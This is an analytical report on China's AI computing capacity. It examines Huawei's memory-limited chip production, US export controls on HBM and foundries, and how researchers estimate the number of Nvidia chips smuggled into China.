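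National targets are also hard to compare with current totals because the units may differ. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry wants 9.8 million petaflops by 2030. If the units match, the target is about six times China's 2025 total and implies growth of 44% a year, while world capacity has been growing by 230% a year. China's share would shrink sharply if both rates held, though neither a five-year target nor a recent trend is a reliable forecast.

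### How much does the unit matter?

Nearly all of these estimates measure chips by rated speed, and the choice of unit can affect the total for China more than the number of smuggled chips does. Rated speed understates the H20's value for inference. If chips were measured by memory bandwidth, the H20s in ChinaTalk's total would equal almost 1.8 million H100s instead of 224,000. China's share of the world total would rise by a much smaller factor, because American companies also have many chips with fast memory.

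Rated speeds probably overstate the compute that Chinese-made chips provide. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. ChinaTalk also doubts that the chips reach their advertised speeds, and notes that independent testers had not yet been able to measure the speed of Huawei's chips. If Chinese-made chips delivered only 70% of their rated speed relative to an H100, ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute they provide would fall by about 270,000 H100e.

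Epoch AI projects that a sixth building at Horinger, with about 76,000 of Huawei's next-generation Ascend 950DT chips, will add 37,000 H100e in 2028. That counts each 950DT as about half an H100, less than the older 910C, although Huawei designed the new chip for more demanding work, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets on 160,000 Huawei Chips to Power AI Push*. A company that replaced its 910Cs with 950DTs could therefore run its models better but appear in the data to have lost compute.

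ChinaTalk also did not subtract chips that had burned out. The oldest A100s in its total date from 2020, but they make up only about 2% of it, so the total would hardly change even if all of them had failed.

### The forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who has also studied chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Cottier and Bye rate the B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 H100e. At that rate, the forecast is about 800,000 H100e, with an interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million. Grunewald compared it with a single campus that Oracle was building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, which would hold over 300,000 B300-equivalents.

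Grunewald expected legal imports of H200s to provide about 60% of the forecast total and Huawei about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips, along with Ascends that foreign factories had made illegally for Chinese intermediaries. The forecast did not include rented chips.

An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the 60% comes to about 480,000 chips. This part of the forecast was too low if the roughly 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong warehouses count as acquired. But Beijing held most of those chips back, so the forecast was much too high if chips count only once mainland companies can use them.

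Huawei's 25% share is 200,000 H100e, or about 263,000 of its 910Cs. Cottier and Bye put total 910C sales at 907,000 by the end of March 2026, compared with 650,000 in ChinaTalk's count. If the difference is all new sales, Huawei nearly reached the forecast for the year in about one quarter. But some of the difference may come from revisions to Epoch AI's data, which both figures use. Outlook Business reported in September that memory shortages might have limited Huawei's output of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands for the year.

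The forecast did not include the 3 million or more RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that Chinese firms had reportedly ordered. If each card had a TPP just below 4,800, it would be equal to 0.3 H100e, and the order would total about 900,000 H100e, more than Grunewald expected from all sources together. That TPP is a generous assumption, and cards ordered in the autumn may not arrive before the end of the year.

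Chinese demand could grow much faster than any of these supplies. ChinaTalk calculated that if inference grew fivefold in 2026, in line with worldwide growth in tokens, China would need a stock of about 11 million H100e by the end of the year. It would have to add more than 8 million, roughly ten times Grunewald's forecast. Companies that can't buy enough chips have to use their own more intensively, rent abroad or turn users away, so estimates based on workloads will overstate the stock most when chips are scarce.

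## How many AI chips can China make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, produced about 800,000 of them in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's totals for those years are 4.5 million and 5.9 million, and its chips are much faster, so Huawei's 2026 output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Outsiders make such estimates by counting the parts that go into each chip and working out which part runs out first, which in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory.

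### Counting dies and memory

An AI chip starts as one or more dies, pieces of silicon that a foundry (a contract chip factory) cuts from a round wafer. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each and 128 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in eight 16 GB stacks. A packaging company joins the dies and memory stacks into a finished chip.

To estimate output, an analyst needs to know how many wafers the foundry allocates to the chip, how many dies fit on each wafer, what share of them work (the yield), how many dies the company got from abroad, and how many HBM stacks it has. Whichever is scarcer, dies or HBM stacks, limits the number of finished chips.

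The following example uses the 910C and only Chinese parts. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article, forecast that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Most of that capacity goes to other products, such as phone processors. Suppose SMIC gives 10,000 wafers a month to the 910C. About 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer. Epoch AI cites reported SMIC yields of below 50%, so suppose that 30% of the dies work:

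10,000 × 80 × 0.30 × 12 months = 2.88 million dies, enough for 1.44 million chips

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026:

2 million ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips

Huawei could finish 250,000 chips and would have nearly 2.4 million dies left over. SMIC's yield would have to fall to about 5% before a shortage of dies limited production. The article's own estimate is 250,000 to 300,000 chips. If a fifth of the chips fail during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, 250,000 chips would become 200,000 working ones.

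Yield depends heavily on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-processor dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. At that rate, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, compared with 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies. Huawei chose a die size of roughly 400 square millimetres for its next chip, the Ascend 950, probably to improve yield.

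### The dies from Taiwan

SMIC's yields mattered less in 2024 and 2025 because Huawei had a large stock of TSMC dies, despite US rules meant to stop it from getting them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* put the stock at 2.9 million dies. If Huawei used 800,000 of them in the older 910B, which has one die, it would have had enough left for 1.05 million 910Cs, which have two each. In July 2025, Epoch AI gave a lower figure of over 2 million dies.

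In October 2024, TechInsights, a research firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in a 910B. TSMC then halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered identical chips, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024), which cites Reuters. TSMC says it complied with all regulations. A year later, TechInsights found that the 910C also had TSMC dies, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

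A teardown can show where the parts of one chip came from, but not how many other chips are like it. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suggested that SMIC might have made few or none of the dies in Huawei's 910B and 910C chips. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. The teardowns are compatible with both views. Which view is right matters for later years, because Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by about mid-2026.

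### How many did Huawei make in 2025?

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 12 June 2025 that the US government expected Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips to be "at or below 200,000" that year, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He said that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that he was answering lawmakers who feared that China was gaining ground, but that he also warned them against "a false sense of security".

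Most other estimates were higher:

| Source | Date | Huawei AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer |
| Epoch AI, citing reports of Huawei's target | July 2025 | 400,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 |

Kessler may have meant only chips with dies made in China, whereas the 805,000 figure includes chips with TSMC dies. If he meant all finished chips, his figure of 200,000 was about a quarter of the later estimates. Patel and colleagues called his figure "significantly off the mark".

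McGuire attributed to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The September article gives a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, but as a forecast for 2026 using only Chinese memory. McGuire intended the 800,000 case as an aggressive assumption, but it is the likely outcome in two of the most detailed estimates. Those estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis data on memory production.

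### Where the memory for 2026 comes from

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by matching each type of chip to a supply of memory. In the last column, each 910C counts as 0.76 H100e and each 950, in either version, as about 0.5.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
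| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total at 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's share is at most 6%, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100e.

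The stockpile estimate starts from the 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before US controls took effect. At 16 GB each, Huawei's 80% share comes to 166 million GB. Epoch AI subtracts 122 million GB for the 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei had already made, including packaging losses. The remaining 45 million GB or so is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

The figures for smuggled HBM are much weaker. Epoch AI took the monthly revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung memory, treated everything above the normal level as smuggling, and divided that excess by an assumed price of $15 per GB. It calls the result highly speculative. If the rows for the 950DT and 910C included no smuggled memory, the estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips would fall by about 230,000.

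The largest row comes from a press report of how many 950PRs Huawei planned to ship, so it depends on Huawei keeping to its plan. Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, but the 950PR makes that forecast now look wrong. They thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. The chip processes many tokens at once at that stage, as in training, so memory bandwidth matters less than when the model writes its answer. A shortage of HBM therefore limits Huawei's production of chips for writing answers more than its total chip production.

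In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited a lower estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, from the Institute for Progress. At 2.5 H100e each, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. By either estimate, Huawei's output is a few per cent of the American total or less.

### From 2026 to 2028

Epoch AI projects that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would reach just under a million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's. The projection relies on SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei would get only 65% of CXMT's HBM by then, because other Chinese chip companies need it too.

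A twentyfold increase in wafers closes so little of the gap because Nvidia's chips are also improving. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as China can supply to Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per GB of memory, so its total computing power is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times but the difference in computing power per GB to grow to 9 times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. Huawei's projected output is closer to Nvidia's in memory bandwidth, at 3.2% in 2028.

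Smuggling would have to grow enormously to change this. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Reasons to expect more

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations. Its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would come close to the B200 that Nvidia released in late 2024. Huawei also plans to link up to 8,192 chips in a single system to make up for weak chips with large numbers of them. These product plans don't show how many chips or systems Huawei can build. McGuire calculated that even in the high case, Huawei could make only about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027.

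Chinese developers are also using domestic chips more, and Epoch AI thinks this could help Huawei find and fix weaknesses in its software. In July 2025, Epoch AI reported that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Training on Huawei's Ascend chips has proved harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

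Chinese memory production could also grow faster than expected. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 in an optimistic scenario where China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. That is more than half of what Nvidia will produce in 2026, but no more than 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### The December 2024 controls on memory

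*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) was the first BIS rule to control HBM. It requires a licence to send an HBM stack to China if the stack's memory bandwidth density, which is its bandwidth divided by its area, exceeds 2 GB per second per square millimetre. For example, a stack that transfers 400 GB per second and covers 110 square millimetres has a density of about 3.6.

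BIS used density so that buyers could not avoid the limit by using more, smaller HBM stacks. It used the same reasoning for processors in 2023. Patel and colleagues describe the rule as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E, an older type, but BIS wrote that all HBM stacks then in production exceeded the threshold. By default, BIS denies licences to Chinese-owned companies and approves them for foreign-owned companies operating in China.

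SemiAnalysis reported that suppliers exploited the exemption for memory already packaged with a processor by sending HBM to China attached to chips that did not work. It believes this trade stopped after it exposed the scheme in 2025.

Exporters did not have to comply until 31 December, four weeks after BIS announced the rule. Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China that month, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). That is enough for 875,000 910Cs before packaging losses, more than all the AI chips Huawei made in the following year. BIS had acted quickly in 2022 to prevent this kind of stockpiling. The press had reported for months that HBM controls were coming, so some of the buying had begun before the announcement.

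Public research on Huawei's chips may have contributed to the rule, but BIS did not record that it did. BIS wrote that it was adding the control because China's own AI chips "rely upon imported HBM", without saying how it knew. Elsewhere in the rule it mentions "substantial open source and unclassified information", but that passage concerns Chinese efforts to replace foreign chipmaking equipment. The teardown that found Korean memory in the 910C came ten months after the rule, and SemiAnalysis published its count of 13 million stacks in September 2025, so neither can have prompted the rule, though both can help judge its effects.

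### The January 2025 checks on foundries

TSMC's dies reached Huawei partly because a foundry can't easily tell how fast a customer's chip will be. Since 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat a chip as suspicious if it had HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But some chips with fewer transistors could exceed the legal limits. A customer could also order small dies and have another company package several of them into one fast chip.

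In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that any processor made with 16-nanometre or more advanced technology is a controlled data-centre chip, unless one of these conditions applies:

- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer is based in Taiwan or certain allied countries and gives the foundry information to report to BIS.
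- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same.

BIS started with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. From 2027, the transistor limit rises for chips without HBM.

The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the number that its manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, so it doesn't have to trust the customer's count. At 90 million per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 7-nanometre process, a die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 333 square millimetres. One of the 910C's dies, at 665 square millimetres, would have about 60 billion.

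Public evidence is more strongly linked to this rule than to the memory controls. TechInsights told TSMC about its finding before publishing it, and TSMC then notified the Commerce Department, according to The Straits Times' *US alerted by TSMC of possible use of its chip by Huawei* (2024). BIS officials met TSMC executives in mid-October to discuss its supply chain (BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC* (2024)). BIS issued the rule three months later. It wrote that it had used "open-source reporting, public comments, industry analysis" and other information to assess its controls, and that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical".

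However, BIS did not name TechInsights, Huawei's 910B or Sophgo when it explained its reasons. It said it had concluded "over the past year" that the rules needed changing, so it may have started work before the teardown. The record shows that BIS used public reporting of this kind, and press accounts show that the teardown alerted the government to a specific case. That case plausibly shaped the rule, but no document confirms it.

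### The same figures, opposite policies

Estimates of Huawei's output also featured in the argument over selling Nvidia's H200 to China. In a letter to the commerce secretary, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, quoted a Bloomberg report that the officials who decided to allow sales had considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 (House Select Committee on China 2025). CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that performed as well as a leading Nvidia one, had also impressed officials. If Chinese companies can buy good chips at home, withholding American ones reduces Nvidia's sales without denying China much compute.

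Moolenaar concluded instead that the controls were working, because CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many chips as the Nvidia system and the 910C's critical parts came from Taiwan and South Korea. McGuire agreed, and calculated that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's output.

The forecast of a few million is hard to reconcile with the memory supply. Three million 910Cs would need 24 million HBM stacks, about twelve times what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in 2026. If Huawei did build that many chips, they would equal about 2.3 million H100e, or a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony six months earlier. The two figures are for different years, but for both to be right, Huawei would have had to increase production at least tenfold in one year while its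 stock of foreign parts was running out.

Moolenaar asked for the evidence behind the decision by 15 January 2026, the day the new licensing policy ended up taking effect. In July, Kessler played down the sales, telling Congress there had been "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026).

China's low chip output supports the view that American chips add to its supply, as the Institute for Progress argued about the H20. It is weaker evidence of how much the controls have achieved. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. But HBM has been scarce everywhere. American chip designers bought nearly all the world's supply in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Even without the controls, Huawei would have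 had to outbid Nvidia and Google for HBM and would probably have obtained far less than it wanted.

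## How are smuggled chips counted?

Researchers estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China by collecting the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, then estimating how many more there were. The most detailed attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that smuggled chips totaled 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. Its 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been uncovered.

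### The forecast of 2023

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) was published a week after BIS revised the chip limits. Its best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. In later years, a concerted smuggling effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. The forecast did not cover how likely such an effort was, which IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, the earlier research behind the CNAS paper, had treated as a separate question.

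The simulations behind the forecast produced estimates ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips a year. The two researchers who made the forecast later restated it as a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

In June 2025, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval from roughly 20,000 to 800,000. The central estimate is eleven times the midpoint of the same two researchers' earlier forecast, though still within the range of their original simulations.

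The same people made both estimates with similar models, so this is not a clean test of the forecast. Individual cases offer a separate check. Journalists described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. Two entries in Epoch AI's list of cases total exactly $390 million and contain 15,600 chips. Together, these cases involve about 24,800 chips, twice the forecast's midpoint. Nobody has shown that all of those chips reached China, or did so in 2024, but the forecast does look too low.

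### How CNAS reached 140,000

Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes. In the first, shell companies abroad buy modest numbers of chips, and many small vendors sell them in China. The calculation is:

chips per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor per year

The Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers in July 2024 and made direct contact with 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist used a 90% interval of 38 to 150 sellers, roughly half to double that number. They assumed an average seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or about 200 to 12,000 a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are 75 sellers and about 1,570 chips a year each, which multiply to roughly 118,000 chips a year.

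The volume per vendor is the weakest input. The paper's tally of news reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, the bottom of its range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips. The paper uses a higher figure because reporters had documented single deals in the thousands, and because the most professional smugglers may have avoided reporters. Those are good reasons to go above 200, but they don't show how far, and the higher figure makes the result about eight times as large.

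In the second route, a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia buys chips in bulk and passes some of them on. In the model, one to ten such companies each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40% to 99% of them. Three companies that bought 30,000 chips each and diverted 70% would add 63,000 smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20% chance that this route had operated alongside the first in 2024, a 75% chance that the first had operated alone, and a 5% chance that their whole account was wrong. In the two largest cases alleged since then, a Southeast Asian company bought in bulk, so the second route probably deserves more weight, at least for 2025.

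The paper also reports a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips for sale in December 2024. The paper describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and several sellers can advertise the same chips.

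They wrote in one passage that the evidence "strongly suggests" smugglers brought in at least 100,000 chips in 2024, and in another that this was "more likely than not". Their model supports only the weaker wording. If its results follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), there is about a 60% chance that the total exceeded 100,000.

### The cases behind Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI built its model on twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. It left out attempts that are known to have failed.

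| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Two Singapore cases | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Eight smaller cases | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Published total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The rows don't add up exactly because some figures are rounded. The allegations about Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 90% of the H100e, so the estimate depends heavily on how much of them is true.

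#### Supermicro

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 chips in those servers implies a price of about $31,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. At $40,000 per chip, the servers would contain 62,500 chips.

According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China, in April and May 2025. That would be about 16,000 chips at the same price. But prosecutors also allege that the buyer, an unnamed company, could not have stored or used everything it ordered and that most of its servers went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers went there.

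One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed but weaker evidence of its size. Supermicro is not a defendant, but its co-founder Wally Liaw is. He denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial will start in March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*).

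#### Megaspeed

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimated that Megaspeed may have diverted between zero and 50,000 chips, the upper figure being the difference between the two counts.

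Nvidia disputes that any chips are missing. It told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be, and in December that it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses. It did not say how many chips were there. According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware.

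Timing could explain some of the gap. According to Malaysian trade records that Stanciuc cites, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company. If Bloomberg's import total includes those chips and Nvidia finished counting before they arrived, they would explain about a third of the gap.

Stanciuc also relays a later Bloomberg finding that Nvidia, in a count it gave US officials, had undercounted its hardware partners' chip sales to Megaspeed by 50,000. The undercount doesn't show that chips left a data centre, but it makes Nvidia's assurances less useful, because the company could find every chip on an incomplete list and still miss thousands.

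No court has tested any of this. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it in June 2025. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reported no public charges or court filings as of 1 December 2026. Since February 2025, Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware.

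On smuggling in general, Nvidia has said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit" and that the company cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels. If Nvidia cannot see this, it cannot confirm or refute a national total. Grunewald and Fist argue that US law gives chip companies little reason to find out more, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations.

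#### The Singapore servers

The Singapore cases show how easily an analyst could count the same chips twice. In November 2026, prosecutors there charged a fifth person, a company director, over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 7,300 chips. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) lists the others charged, including Li Ming, who already has a row in Epoch AI's table. The 15,600 chips that Epoch AI had counted seven months earlier may or may not include the chips in these servers.

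The charges are for fraud and related offences, so they don't establish where the chips ended up. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reported that the servers went from Singapore to Malaysia and "possibly" contained Nvidia AI chips.

### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI uses a computer to draw random values for each uncertain quantity many times, which produces a range of totals. A simplified version with single values has three steps:

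1. Count 75% of the Supermicro figure and 50% of the Megaspeed figure, the midpoints of the assumed ranges, and all the other cases. This reduces 282,000 H100e to about 189,000.
2. Multiply by 80%, Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of the reports, to get about 151,000.
3. Divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. At Epoch AI's median of about 25%, the total is 604,000.

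Epoch AI's median estimate for this half of the model is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Total after discounting doubtful cases | Total if every allegation is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 600,000 | 1.1 million |
| 60% | 250,000 | 470,000 |
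| 80% | 190,000 | 350,000 |

Lowering the rate from 80% to 10% raises the discounted total from 190,000 to 1.5 million, a range that covers nearly all of the published interval. The arguments over Megaspeed matter much less, because removing it entirely would cut the estimate of 600,000 by about 30%.

No data show what share of chip smuggling authorities detect, so Epoch AI chose a rate based partly on estimates that they detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It set the rate higher than those for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace earlier shipments. But investigations take time, so some smuggling from 2025 was probably still under investigation when Epoch AI published in April 2026.

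Using a single detection rate for all cases may also be wrong. Large schemes involve more people, paperwork and shipments, so investigators are probably more likely to notice them. Suppose they detect 80% of the volume in schemes as big as Supermicro's but only 10% in small ones. The two large cases would then imply 161,000 H100e and the small ones about 225,000. The total is under 400,000, well below the estimate from a uniform 25% rate.

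The estimate is also hard to update. If the detection rate stays at 25%, each newly discovered chip adds four to the total, before any discount for doubtful reports. But the model may have already included that chip among the undetected ones. Anyone who adds the cases from late 2026 should therefore raise the detection rate too, and there is no agreed way to decide by how much.

### Counting sales inside China

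The second half of the model covers the market in China, where selling controlled chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the volume per vendor, as CNAS did, and uses CNAS's ranges for 2024. For 2025 it widens the vendor range to 20–200, because reporters published fewer counts that year.

The estimate also raises the upper limit to 40,000 chips a year per vendor to allow for larger vendors from April to July 2025, when the US government had blocked H20 sales. The Financial Times had reported that more than $1 billion of chips were smuggled in that period, almost $400 million of them by one seller. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips. The one seller would then have moved about 9,600 chips in roughly three months, a rate of nearly 40,000 a year.

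CNAS used one average volume for all vendors, so a high draw makes the whole market large and the range becomes very wide. Drawing a separate volume for each vendor would make the range too narrow, because high and low values would largely cancel out. Epoch AI's model falls between these approaches by giving vendors a shared market-wide factor as well as their own variation.

Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling instead of going through a vendor. Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82% of smuggled chips, so it raises the total by about a fifth to cover the rest. The resulting median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

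Documented sales are much smaller than Epoch AI's combined estimate of 480,000 H100e for 2025. Epoch AI converts the Financial Times total to 44,000 H100e, which would be about 176,000 over a full year at that pace. The newspaper could count only the sales it found, so its figure is probably too low, but most of the estimate still consists of assumed sales.

Other investigations identify buyers but don't measure volume. C4ADS, a research group that traces illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents for The New York Times. It found 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips, some of them on a US blacklist for supporting China's military. This is good evidence of who wanted the chips, but a list of 12 buyers isn't enough to estimate a national total.

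### Combining the two halves

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the model's estimates of chips diverted and chips reaching buyers should match. Epoch AI combines the two by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion because the evidence for it is more specific. The combined median is 660,000 H100e.

A reader can't reproduce that figure from the published numbers alone, because some of the inputs are missing or inconsistent:

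- Epoch AI does not give the weights for the two halves.
- It gives ranges for the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases but not how likely each value within them is.
- The main text puts the 90% interval for the detection rate at 10% to 80%, while a note puts it at 10% to 60%.

The weights can be roughly reconstructed by assuming that the diversion and resale estimates are independent draws from lognormal distributions. Weights of 60% for diversion and 40% for resale then give a median of about 660,000 and an interval of roughly 290,000 to 1.5 million, which nearly matches the published result. Other combinations of assumptions might match it too.

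Applying the same split directly to the two medians would give about 600,000. The extra 60,000 comes from the method of averaging, because both halves have a long tail of very high values and one high draw is enough to pull up an average.

Averaging also narrows the interval, but this is justified only if the errors in the two halves are independent. Five of the cases appear in both halves, and some of the servers the Financial Times found on sale in China may also have been among those in the Supermicro indictment. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow.

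### Why three similar estimates are not three confirmations

The table compares Epoch AI's medians with those of CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025, as Epoch AI reports them.

| Quantity | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

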